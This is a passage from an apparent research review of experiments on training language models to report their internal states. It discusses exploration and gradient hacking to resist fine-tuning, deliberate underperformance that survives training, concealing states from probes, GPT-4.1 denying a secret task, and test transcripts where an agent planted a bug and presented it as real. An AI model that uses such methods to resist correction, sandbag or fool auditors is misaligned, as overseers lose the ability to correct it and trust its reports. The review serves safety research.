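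Research on tamper resistance gives another reason to doubt that a model could resist fine-tuning. Developers in that field try to give models safety properties that survive further fine-tuning. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* points out that one leading method optimises all of a model's weights for this purpose, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning still undo it. A model that controls only its own activations and outputs should find resistance harder than those developers do. The argument applies only to supervised fine-tuning of models that are at most roughly as capable as humans, and it would weaken if tamper resistance improved.

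### Avoiding an answer

Ngo (2022) proposes a broader definition in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*. A model influences its own training in this sense if it knows something about where training could lead that the training algorithm doesn't use, and uses that knowledge to affect how it develops, even if the effect later fades. The simplest example is a model that knows which answer would earn a reward but doesn't give it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model does, so the answer stays rare. Ngo and others now call this exploration hacking. According to *Exploration Hacking*, an entry in an online glossary, it works by changing the data the model learns from, whereas gradient hacking interferes with the optimisation.

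Exploration hacking requires much less of a model, as the reward formula shows. Suppose that disclosure now earns 1 and reassurance 0, but the model discloses only once in a thousand answers. The average gradient towards disclosure is about 0.001, which is 250 times weaker than at even odds. If no sampled answer contains a disclosure, all the answers earn the same reward, so there is no gradient towards disclosure. The objection that gradient descent gradually removes the resisting weights doesn't apply here, because those weights don't make any sampled answer earn less than the others. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem by training the model on the missing answer directly, but developers have to know what that answer is.

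Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) describe five stages by which reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour. Training has to include situations that could prompt the behaviour, and the model has to act differently at least occasionally. Acting differently then has to change the reward, the reward has to change the weights, and the new weights have to change what the model does in other situations. The behaviour can survive if any stage fails, and ordinary flaws in training can cause a stage to fail even if the model isn't acting strategically.

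In experiments where models debated each other, researchers found that deliberate underperformance can persist through training. The models tried to underperform on certain questions but did it badly, so they lost reward and training updated them. The underperformance persisted anyway. Improvement on other questions had stopped carrying over to the ones the models were trying to get wrong. Some of the same researchers have helped to train other models to hold back deliberately, and some of those models resisted reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that training can fail to remove such behaviour, but it is little evidence about whether the behaviour would arise unprompted.

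At several of the five stages, a model that concealed its internal states would face weak pressure to stop. Developers may seldom ask the relevant question, and if they can't check the answer, an honest one may get no more reward than a false one. To reduce concealment there, corrections on checkable questions, such as which expert the router picked, would have to generalize to uncheckable ones. Perez and Long's proposal depends on this generalization. Brown and colleagues also note that a KL penalty helps preserve an unwanted behaviour if the model already had it when training began. A developer who uses the penalty to protect a model's internal states may therefore also preserve concealment.

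Ngo is unsure that the broad category is useful, because it includes a lot of behaviour that nobody would call hacking. A model would fit the definition if it knew that taking over a datacentre would earn a high reward but never did it because it had learned to obey people. So would a model that refused to give a false reassurance even though it knew raters would reward one, and developers would presumably be pleased with that refusal.

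Training can also fail to bring out an ability for ordinary reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) treats gradient hacking as a smaller concern than problems such as fine-tuning that needs more examples than developers have. Likewise, if training does not get a model to report some state, the most likely reason is that the model hasn't learned to read that state.

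### What a strategic report would require

To shape its reports over the course of training for its own ends, a model would need

- a goal that outlasts the episode, meaning a single attempt at a task from prompt to score;
- knowledge of how developers use the reports;
- some control over the reports or the states they describe;
- enough stability for the goal and the false reports to survive further training.

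A single strategic report requires less. GPT-4.1 denied having a secret task when it had only an instruction to keep the task secret and enough understanding to recognise a question about it.

Report training seems least likely to supply the lasting goal. Training on accurate labels rewards accuracy, and a model can learn to reassure raters who reward reassurance without having any goal. Gradient hacking similarly requires an aim other than doing well in the current episode. In *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, Karnofsky thinks early transformative systems are less likely to hack gradients than to simply behave in whatever way scores well in training. A system that does the latter might still mislead raters to get a better score, but it would have no reason to protect its reports from later training. If another part of training gave a model a lasting goal, however, report training could give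 it a new way to pursue that goal.

Knowledge is much easier for a model to acquire. A model that receives scores on thousands of reports can learn which answers developers accept and which errors they miss, as a human simulator does. It would also have to learn a report's consequences, for example that an admission could lead developers to retrain it or delay its release. Training it to report doesn't necessarily teach it this, but published accounts of audits might.

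Any model that writes its own reports has some control over them. Control over the underlying states matters when developers compare the reports with a probe or have a separate verbalizer write them. Models can change some of their activations when told to, but to mislead a particular probe, a model would also need some idea of what the probe responds to. Training with shared weights might make this easier by strengthening the connection from states to words, if that also strengthens the connection from words to states. This is a conjecture and does not follow mathematically from a report loss.

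The stability of a false report under further training depends mainly on whether developers can tell that it is false. If they know the right answer, they can train on it directly, and evidence from fine-tuning suggests that this would be hard for current models to resist. If nobody knows the right answer, as with "Do you believe you are being tested?", developers have no correct label to train on, and a false report could survive even without gradient hacking.

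## Experiments on whether self-report training changes the model's internals

The first direct test of whether self-prediction changes a network used models far smaller than any chatbot. Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST collection), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB). Some of the networks also had to output a prediction of their own hidden activations. With *a* for the list of *n* activations and *â* for the prediction, the loss was

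$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,\lVert \hat a - a\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss is for the classification task and the second is for self-prediction, and each is weighted by its own value of *w*. The loss doesn't hold the activations *a* fixed, so training could change them as well as the prediction.

The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, and the experimenters gave self-prediction a weight of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. For IMDB they used a small text network with weights of 100 and 500. They trained every version ten times. Before comparing the networks, they removed the self-prediction outputs so all networks for a given task had the same shape.

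### Simpler networks

One of the two measures of complexity that Premakumar and colleagues used was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. A small standard deviation means that many weights are close to zero, so many of the layer's inputs have little effect on its output. But the measure also depends on scale. If the activations double and the final weights halve, the standard deviation halves even though the network classifies everything exactly as before.

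The other measure, the local learning coefficient, avoids this problem in theory. It describes how many combinations of weights must be set precisely to keep the loss low. For a network with two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings that keep the loss below some small ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area. If the loss is *w*₁² alone, the second weight doesn't matter, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so halving ε leaves 71% of the area. The coefficient is the exponent of ε in the area, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution.

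Self-prediction lowered both the learning coefficient and the spread of the final weights on all three tasks. The learning coefficient fell further as the weight on self-prediction rose, which is good evidence that self-prediction was the cause. The spread mostly followed the same pattern, although on CIFAR-10 increasing the weight on self-prediction didn't narrow it further. Accuracy on the main task barely changed in most networks and rose slightly on IMDB.

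The exceptions were the MNIST networks with 64 and 128 hidden units when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50. Their average accuracy on the digits was low, presumably because self-prediction interfered with learning to classify them. Their learning coefficients mean little, since the coefficient describes the neighbourhood of a solution and training had not reached one.

The coefficients are estimates, even for the networks that trained properly. Premakumar and colleagues obtained them by taking random steps around the trained weights, and chose the step size by judging whether the loss curves looked right. One standard check on this kind of sampling gave lower values than they expected. The steady decline across weightings is more convincing than any single estimate.

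In the MNIST and IMDB networks, the output layer receives the same activations it has to predict, so it could predict them perfectly by copying them, without the activations changing. The networks changed anyway, which suggests that training lowered the loss partly by altering the activations before the output layer had learned to copy them. The two measures can't confirm this because both describe weights. Premakumar and colleagues conclude that the internal states became simpler, which is plausible, but they showed only that the networks became simpler.

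### Language models that report their own routing

A language model reports in words, so the loss can't act on the state as directly as it does in those small networks. Geiping tested whether the training still changes the state. His main model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts in each routed layer, and he repeated the routing experiments on models from three other families.

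He trained the models on twelve kinds of question in three groups. The first group covers routing, and the second covers the model's next-word probabilities, such as the probability it gave the word that actually followed. The third covers intermediate layers. A technique called the logit lens applies a model's final read-out step to the activations of, say, layer 17, to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. The models had to state the results of this technique without anyone running it for them.

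Geiping collected fresh labels as the model processed each training text. The text contains an ordinary prompt, a question about one of the prompt's words, and the beginning of an answer. The software records which expert the router picks for that word, so it has the correct expert number by the time the model reaches the place where the number belongs, and can score the model's prediction against it. For models that write a number like 212 as three separate digits, the software runs the text once with placeholders to find the answer, and again with the answer filled in to compute the loss.

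In a second stage, the model wrote its own replies in conversation, including its answer to the question about its internals. The software then processed the finished conversation, read off the correct answer and trained the model only at the position of its answer. After every training step, it copied the new weights to the system that generated the conversations, so that new conversations came from the updated model.

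The results varied greatly by question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the second stage, with a separate model for each group of questions. The lookup column shows how well one would have done by always giving the most frequent answer for each word and layer.

| Question | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest at this layer? | 19.0 | 62.8 |
| Which expert ranked third (or another given place)? | 8.6 | 26.5 |
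| What share of the routing weight went to the top expert? | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| What was the likeliest next word, other than the one that followed? | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| How uncertain was the next-word prediction, in bits? | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| From which layer on did the final prediction stay the same? | 40.2 | 42.1 |

The model that named the top expert 62.8% of the time still got 44.7% right on the questions where the lookup table was wrong, so it had learned more than which expert usually handles which word. But it hardly learned to report the share of the routing weight, and it did almost no better than the table on the question about layers.

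The true answers changed during training, and Geiping describes the change as considerable in most of the three groups. Numerical noise can also change which expert the router picks, but for this model it mostly does so less than 1% of the time. Where the true answer had changed, the trained model mostly gave the new one.

This shows that the models hadn't just memorised facts about the network they started from. It doesn't show that report training changes the models' internal states more than other training does, because any fine-tuning will change some routing decisions, and Geiping doesn't compare the change with the effect of a similar amount of training on an unrelated task. It also doesn't show that the models read the new state, since they could have learned to predict the new answers from the text.

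Two further tests of whether the model reads its internal state, rather than inferring the answer from the text, gave mixed results. When two experts are almost tied, the router's pick can depend on whether the computer processes the text alone or in a batch with others. Because the text is the same either way, the model could identify the winner only from its internal state. It correctly named one of the two tied experts, but its choice between them was effectively a guess. Geiping also forced the router to pick different experts, which had never happened in training. Accuracy fell but stayed significantly above chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one.

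### What else changed in the trained models

Training on reports mostly left the models' other abilities intact, though some scores fell much more than the average. The LFM model trained on all twelve questions went from 83.9% to 82.9% on school maths problems and from 90.4% to 89.3% on following instructions, but from 87.8% to 79.8% on a harder set of maths problems. The version trained only on the intermediate-layer questions fell from 68.5% to 39.0% on trivia. In the worst case, a Qwen model trained on next-word probabilities dropped by almost 30 points on the school maths problems after the first stage. Geiping attributes the losses to insufficient tuning of the training settings, which may well be right, since other versions of the same models did not have these losses.

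Measures of honesty and harmfulness stayed broadly the same. On tests of situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the models made fewer claims that only a human with a body could truthfully make. For example, they were less likely to go along with a request to scratch someone's head. They also seemed slightly more aware of being evaluated. Both shifts were small, but the second matters to auditors who hope to ask a model whether it believes it is being tested, because training on unrelated questions may have changed its answer.

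The training also changed the model's reports on states it had not covered. Geiping ran an experiment like Lindsey's, adding a concept's pattern to the model's activations and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. The original LFM model never claimed to. After both stages of training on next-word probabilities, it claimed to in 20.6% of the cases with an added pattern and 34.9% of the cases without one. The training had made the model more likely to report an added pattern but no better at detecting one.

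### Moving a state to where a model can report it

A model's internal state can also change before the model reports it accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained language models to choose between two products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had a hidden formula that gave random weights to five product attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about noise and little about price when choosing a washing machine. The models learned only from examples of the characters' choices. In separate conversations, the experimenters asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute, but never trained them on these reports.

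The main model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose according to the hidden formulas before it could accurately report the weights behind its choices. At an early checkpoint, the weights that the experimenters inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the hidden formulas but only 0.25 with those the model reported. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

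To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adapter from the network's 64 layers step by step. At the later checkpoint, the removal affected both the choices and the reports five or six layers earlier than before, so the preferences had moved towards the beginning of the network. They suspect that the model's existing mechanism for putting things into words is in the middle layers and can use a preference only if it is available by then.

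A second experiment supports this more strongly because it directly controlled which layers were trained. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model with 40 layers, had failed to report its preferences accurately when the adapter covered every layer. When Atkinson and colleagues restricted the adapter to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. When they trained only the later layers, the reports were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the choices, and nobody has fully explained the negative correlations. An accurate reporter based on Gemma-4 31B, from a different family of models, also held its preferences in early layers, though its accuracy had risen together with its choices instead of jumping later.

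Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a way to detect accurate reporting without reading the reports. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score for one model is weak evidence that its reports are wrong.

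When the experimenters let the model reason in writing before it answered, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, even at the early checkpoint that failed when answering immediately. Perhaps it could imagine some choices and infer the weights from them, much as an outside observer would. In that case, the preferences' location in the model would be a problem only for immediate answers.

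These experiments show how the location of a state affects reporting. They don't test whether report training changes that location, because the training never scored a report. But they make such a change seem more likely, since if a state is easier to report from an earlier layer, training on reports can lower the loss by moving the state there.

### Training what a model would say

Anthropic has deliberately changed a model's internal states by training it on words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces this technique, counterfactual reflection training, along with the Jacobian lens, a way of reading activations. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a pattern of activation that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Comparing the activations at one point in a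 text with these patterns gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

Ordinary chatbot training already changes what the lens shows. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. In the finished chatbot, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before any reply begins. In the same model before chatbot training, it shows only words like "pain" and "feels", so the training changed how the model processed the user's message.

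Reflection training uses this effect. The experimenters collected ten thousand tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5 and cut each one off at a random turn. In one, the model had just stopped a software test from failing by disabling the function being tested. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The same model wrote the answer with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The experimenters then trained the model to give that answer without the principles, computing the loss only on the words of the answer.

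In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one itself. The model had to write a progress summary, and a grader scored the summary from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The other test gave the model 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, for instance by exaggerating a client's legal risks to earn higher fees. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

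The lens also showed more words like "ethical", "honestly" and "constitution" while the model was reading the test prompts. This was almost inevitable, since the lens measures what a model is disposed to say and the training had taught it to say such things when asked. Removing the internal patterns for these words gives better evidence. On the planted-bug test, doing this for 176 such words raised the trained model's score from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on the new internal content. On the role-play test, a similar removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of that effect may be unrelated to what the training added.

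This method is meant to change the model's internals, and the reflections aren't strictly self-reports. Their content came from a list of principles, and nobody checked them against what the model was representing. But that makes the result more relevant to bad self-report training. Although the loss is computed only on the reflection, training can also change how the model processes the earlier text, because the same weights compute those activations. A developer who rewarded a model for saying that it had no worrying goals might likewise change some of what the model represents while it works, or might only teach it to say the sentence. The experiment shows that the internal change is possible, though it tested a trait that the developers wanted, in a model that probably already leaned that way.

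A small outside test suggests that reflection training can overcorrect. *Inoculate or reflect* describes a version of Qwen3-8B that had been fine-tuned to praise users' answers to an arithmetic problem, so that it agreed with wrong answers 52% of the time. Reflection training cut this to 1.8%, but the model then disputed 54% of correct answers, compared with 13% for the original model. The test covered only one model and one training run, so it is weak evidence of how common such side effects are. A developer who tested only for flattery would have missed this one.

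### Whether outsiders can still read the model

Premakumar and colleagues hoped that a network that predicts itself would also be easier for others to predict, but they did not test this. *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post about the same experiments, presents the idea as a neglected approach to alignment.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether self-report training changes a model's internals, using small image classifiers. These networks use attention, which sets how much each part of an image influences the rest of the computation. Some of them also learned to predict their own attention, with 5% of the training weight on that task. A second network had to tell genuine attention patterns from scrambled ones, and it did better when the patterns came from a network that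 predicted its own attention. A further experiment indicated that added complexity in general couldn't explain the gain.

Another possible explanation is that extra layers in the self-predicting networks made their attention patterns easier to recognise, regardless of what the networks had learned about themselves. These layers turned parts of the attention up or down, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention after this adjustment. They recorded unadjusted attention from the other networks. Telling real attention from scrambled attention is also a much easier task than working out what a network is doing.

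In language models, report training has not yet produced the hoped-for gain in legibility. Geiping tested for such a gain and found that linear probes were about as accurate after the training as before. This result is equally evidence against the fear that report training makes a model harder to read. However, a probe that researchers fit afresh after training can find a property that has merely moved. An auditor who keeps using an old probe could still be misled, for instance if the property has shifted by several layers, as the preferences did in the experiments by Atkinson and colleagues.

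Experiments have shown that a language model's internal states change as it learns to report on them, but not that they change more than in other fine-tuning. Training small networks to predict their own internal states made the networks simpler, judging by their weights, but nobody has shown the same for a language model that reports in words. None of these experiments found that the training made a state harder for outsiders to read, but a probe covers only the properties and locations in the network that researchers chose to examine.

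## Experiments on whether trained reports depend on the state they describe

A model can report a state accurately without reading it if it can infer the state from the text. Singh and colleagues found that this could explain some earlier evidence of introspection. In the original experiments, a model was given a few sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then labeled new sentences. Singh and colleagues gave the same labels to a simple classifier that received only the input words, before any of the model's layers had processed them, and it did about as well as the model or better. They also tried labels from a probe fitted to randomly shuffled answers. These labels still depended on the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

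Changing the state and asking again is a better test, but it can also mislead. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that whatever changes the state may also change the report directly. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to take more risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The fine-tuning may have taught it the habit and the description separately, in which case it would keep the description even if it lost the habit. To rule this out, researchers need an intervention that changes the state and couldn't plausibly produce the right report except through that state. That is hard for risk-taking, which has no known location in the network, but much easier when the state is a single number.

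### Overwriting a number inside the model

Tang and colleagues trained some models to report the activation of a single neuron. They trained others to report an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one word draws on an earlier one. A third group reported only whether a feature from a sparse autoencoder was active. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any word.

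The neuron and attention experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, and the feature experiments used Gemma-2-2B. Tang and colleagues repeated the neuron experiments on six other models, the largest with 8 billion weights. In the main experiments, each trained model learned to report one signal, such as the value of one neuron at one position in a short text. For neurons and attention weights, a small added read-out turned the model's final activations into a number, so the model didn't write these reports as text. Models could also learn to write a neuron's value in digits, but these reports were less accurate.

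The experimenters first compare the model's reports with the signal's natural values on new texts. They then overwrite the signal with a different value while the model is running, without changing the text, and check whether the report matches the new value. The reports can pass or fail each check, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Reports on natural values | Reports on overwritten values | Likely explanation |
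|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The model reads the signal |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Causal bypass |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects planted values but can't read ordinary ones |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The model has not learned to report the signal |

Suppose a neuron's activation is usually about 2 on the names of cities. A model could learn this and report 2 for "Paris" without reading the neuron. If the experimenters overwrite the activation with 0.5, the model will still report 2, which shows that its report doesn't depend on the activation. A model that responds only to values that seem out of place might instead report the planted 0.5 correctly but be unable to report the ordinary value.

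Ordinary fine-tuning mostly led to causal bypass. The reports correlated strongly with the natural values but mostly not with the overwritten ones. The main exceptions were signals in early layers and close to the question, where the correlation with overwritten values reached 0.86. For signals in late layers and further back in the text, the correlation was at chance. The models had still learned something from fine-tuning. Before it, Llama answered with a number more than 90% of the time, but the number was unrelated to the neuron's activation.

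### Training on overwritten values

A small calculation shows why natural values give a model little reason to read the signal. Let *a* be the value in the network and *g* the model's best guess from the text, and suppose that the report mixes them:

$$r = (1-q)\,g + q\,a, \qquad r - a = (1-q)\,(g-a)$$

The model only guesses when *q* = 0 and only reads when *q* = 1. If *a* has a variance of 1 and the text predicts 95% of that variance, pure guessing has a mean squared error of 0.05. If the experimenters replace *a* with random values that have the same mean and variance but are unrelated to the text, that error rises 39-fold, to 1.95. Training then pushes the model towards reading much more strongly.

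Tang and colleagues therefore overwrote values during training as well. Their loss was

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{overwritten}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term scores reports on natural values. The second scores reports after the software has replaced the signal with a random value, which becomes the correct answer. The last is a KL penalty, which was left out for attention weights. The best *w* for neurons was 0.01, which put 99% of the accuracy weight on overwritten values. The best values for attention weights and features were 0.95 and 0.9, which put much less weight on overwritten values. The neurons' replacement values were also drawn from ten times the natural range to make them hard to ignore.

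This training made the reports follow overwritten values much more closely, especially for signals in the middle layers. Accuracy on natural values stayed about the same or rose slightly. This gain was larger for unfamiliar text such as Bengali, as one would expect if the ordinary models had relied on clues in English text that didn't carry over. Signals that arose in late layers and early in the text remained hard to report. Few layers are left to carry such a signal to the report, and the KL penalty discourages changes to the last ones.

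The skill was also narrow. Models trained on some layers couldn't report signals from the layers in between, and models trained on as many as 100 neurons couldn't report on 100 others. With a fixed amount of data, a model could learn to report on at most two layers or ten neurons. The skill carried over to longer texts but weakened with length.

Tang and colleagues hoped that describing features in plain language, rather than by number, would help models report on features they hadn't been trained on. Reports on new features became more accurate, but only for natural values, so the models had generalized their guessing. This is a problem for Perez and Long's proposal to test models on kinds of question left out of their training, because a model could pass by guessing well.

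When one model had to report on many positions in a text, ordinary fine-tuning gave more accurate reports of natural values than training on overwritten values did, even though the resulting model did not use the signal. A developer who compared only accuracy on natural values would therefore choose the wrong method.

### Reading a signal without changing it

If the adapter stays off until the question, training can't change how the model processes the earlier text. Tang and colleagues found that models trained this way were about as accurate on natural values, but their reports on overwritten values were no better than chance, even for signals in early layers. Training on overwritten values didn't help in any of the many settings they tried, so this arrangement kept the model from reading the state.

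They conclude that a pretrained model can't report these signals unless training changes how it processes the word where the signal arises. That may not be true of every internal state. Passing on the exact value of one neuron serves no particular purpose in the network, but a suspicion of being tested could affect everything the model writes afterwards, and might already be available when someone asks about it. The experiments didn't test states like that suspicion.

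Training may not have to change the signal much to make it readable. In simplified form, a neuron with activation *a* adds *a* times a fixed pattern *u* to the activations passed to the next layer. Suppose that training changes the pattern to *u* + *d*, where *d* is at right angles to *u*. The neuron now adds

$$a\,(u+d) = a\,u + a\,d$$

Later layers that use the *u* part receive the same signal as before, while the model can read *a* from the *d* part when it reports. The trained weights fit this description. The reported neuron's output weights changed more than those of any other neuron in the layer, and the changes were almost at right angles to the original weights. Changes to the weights that set its activation didn't stand out in the same way. When the experimenters overwrote other neurons, the reports didn't track the overwritten values, so the added signal seems to have been specific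 to the reported neuron.

This is better than making the state larger or simpler to make it easier to report. But the weights don't rule out that the copy affects later layers, and without a KL penalty some of the neurons' natural values changed considerably.

### Explanations that follow a changing behaviour

A model's behaviour is harder to overwrite than a neuron, but training can change it. In *Introspective Coupling*, models trained on explanations of an earlier checkpoint's behaviour came to explain their own current behaviour better.

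One possible reason is that the behaviour had become easier to explain. To test this, the experimenters trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the changed one. It was right 78.5% of the time, less often than the changed model was when explaining itself. They also trained a model to answer questions about invented science, such as how to classify a "sorvian crystal", but trained it to explain its answers only on ordinary questions. It correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the invented questions and 79.8% of its answers to new invented questions. A model that had not been trained on the invented science explained those answers no better than chance.

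The experimenters then copied activations between runs of a model trained on multiple-choice questions with planted hints. Each pair of runs used questions with the same hint but different answers, and the experimenters copied one layer and position at a time. They measured how far each copy moved the model's answer and how far it moved its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 for a model trained without a KL penalty, whose explanations fitted the earlier checkpoint's behaviour better than its own, and 0.20 for the original model.

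This is good evidence that the answer and the explanation came to depend on activations in the same places. It is weaker evidence that the explanation depends on the answer, since information about the hint could reach each separately. The experimenters also looked at the answer the model would give without the hint. The model's explanation changed with that answer only when they copied activations in one direction, and they don't know why.

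Atkinson and colleagues found a similar difference between models that reported their preferences accurately and models that did not. In the accurate models, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. This fits their suspicion that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough.

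It isn't clear when explanations start to follow current behaviour. Agreement between the labels and that behaviour seems to help, but it can't be the only factor. In one experiment in *Introspective Coupling*, raising the learning rate moved a model's behaviour further from its labels and also strengthened its tendency to explain its own current behaviour. The effect also depended on the adapter's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change each set of weights. It was absent up to rank 80 and appeared at rank 96.

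These results concern explanations of behaviour and may not extend to reports of activations. Tang and colleagues looked for the same effect in their neuron experiments and found little of it. Overall, the reports matched the original model's activations slightly better than the current model's, though the opposite was true in late layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because reporting a neuron's activation is too unlike anything in the text the models learned from. Another possible reason is that their adapters had a rank of only 16, well below the rank at which the effect appeared for behaviour.

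### Finding a disturbance and reading a state

Experimenters can also train models to report signals planted in their activations. Geiping classifies the behaviours in *Introspective Coupling* as natural but not internal, and planted signals as internal but not natural, since they don't arise when a model is working normally. Auditors mostly want to know about states that are both internal and natural.

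In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) first showed that yes-or-no questions are unreliable in small models. When they added a concept's pattern to the activations of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it became more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it detected an injected thought. It also became more likely, by almost exactly the same amount, to say that people can breathe underwater without equipment. In an appendix, they treat the correlation between these two increases as evidence of genuine detection, which seems to be a mistake because equal increases give no sign that the model detected anything.

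They therefore added the pattern to one of ten sentences and trained the models to identify which sentence. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over all the layers and strengths they tested; random guessing would score 10%.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 9.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 14.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 16.8 | 28.3 |

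Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two sentences had the stronger pattern. The smallest model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the most favourable setting its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so there was some transfer. They leave open whether the training would help a model detect anything that arises naturally, such as an internal conflict over an ambiguous prompt.

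Locating a planted pattern may take very little ability. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a nine-sentence version of the task on OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. They added patterns four times as large as a typical activation and trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even when the network's weights were random, compared with about 11% for guessing. Early in training it reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

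A large disturbance therefore leaves traces that spread even through an untrained network, and a model can answer correctly if it learns to put those traces into words. Rubin and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the same traces as their probe, but their results suggest that success on this task is weak evidence that a model can report on its ordinary computation. Singh and colleagues found that models often mistook an instruction to be obsessed with some topic for a pattern added to their activations, so the models may have been responding to anything unusual.

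Detecting something unusual could still be part of a more general ability. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that, before answering, models process information about a disturbance and regulate whether to express it. Tang and colleagues found that reports on natural and overwritten neuron values relied on many, but not all, of the same attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. Some heads attended to the relevant word mainly when its value was unusually high or low, and these were more common among the heads that mattered most for reports on overwritten values.

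The partial overlap shows that a model could score well on both halves of the double test without reading ordinary values. It could read only the values that seem out of place and guess the rest from the text. The better results on Bengali text are evidence that the models learned more than this, since guessing should have been less accurate there. A stricter test would overwrite a signal with values close enough to the natural ones that they didn't seem out of place.

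Even a report that depends on the right state can be misleading if the question changes that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes models that rated their own internal states with numbers. Changing an emotional state inside a model moved the ratings as expected, so the ratings depended on that state. But they weren't specific to it, and asking for a rating altered the state. The experimenters wanted to measure the state before the question, but the ratings may have described the state after it.

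### Why bypass is dangerous without any strategy

Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 conversations, a model's state is what an observer would infer from the text. In the other ten, the model suspects a test, though nothing in the text would lead an observer to expect that suspicion. If the model bases its reports only on the text, they are right 99% of the time but wrong in all ten cases that auditors most need to know about. The model isn't trying to mislead anyone, and testing it on more ordinary conversations would make auditors more confident in the reports without revealing the errors.

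The same problem arises when a model changes. If further training gives it a new goal, a report that depends on the goal can change too, while a report based on the text may still describe the old one. Morris and Plunkett argue that training can't give a model stored facts about itself for every situation it will meet, whereas a report that depends on the state could in principle stay accurate in new situations. Bypass would also mislead developers who edited a model's activations to remove an unwanted state and then asked the model whether the state was gone, because the model would give the same answer whether or not the edit had worked.

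If developers used such reports as a second check alongside a monitor that reads the conversation, the reports and the monitor would rely on the same text and would tend to miss the same cases.

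## Experiments on what models register but do not report

A model can strategically misreport an internal state only if it has information about that state. GPT-4.1 misreported information it had when it denied having a secret task, but that information was written in its instructions. Several research groups have since tested whether a model can register a change in its own activations and still deny it.

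### Planting a concept

Most of these experiments use concept injection, a method that Lindsey devised. To find the pattern for "bread", an experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations *h* at one layer just before the reply begins. The experimenter does the same with many other words and subtracts their average. What remains is a list of numbers *v* that distinguishes bread from other topics. In a new conversation, the experimenter adds this list to the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged:

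$$v = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,v$$

Here α sets the injection's strength. The experimenters tell the model in the prompt that a researcher may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one.

Lindsey sets four criteria for counting an answer as introspective. The description has to be accurate and causally grounded. The state also has to influence the description internally, so a model that notices it has mentioned bread in every sentence doesn't qualify, because it is only reading its own output. Finally, the model has to represent the fact that it is in the state (a metacognitive representation), and not merely turn the state into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates an urge to say "love" in a model and asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then say "love" because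 of the urge. It would not have recognised anything about itself until it finished the sentence.

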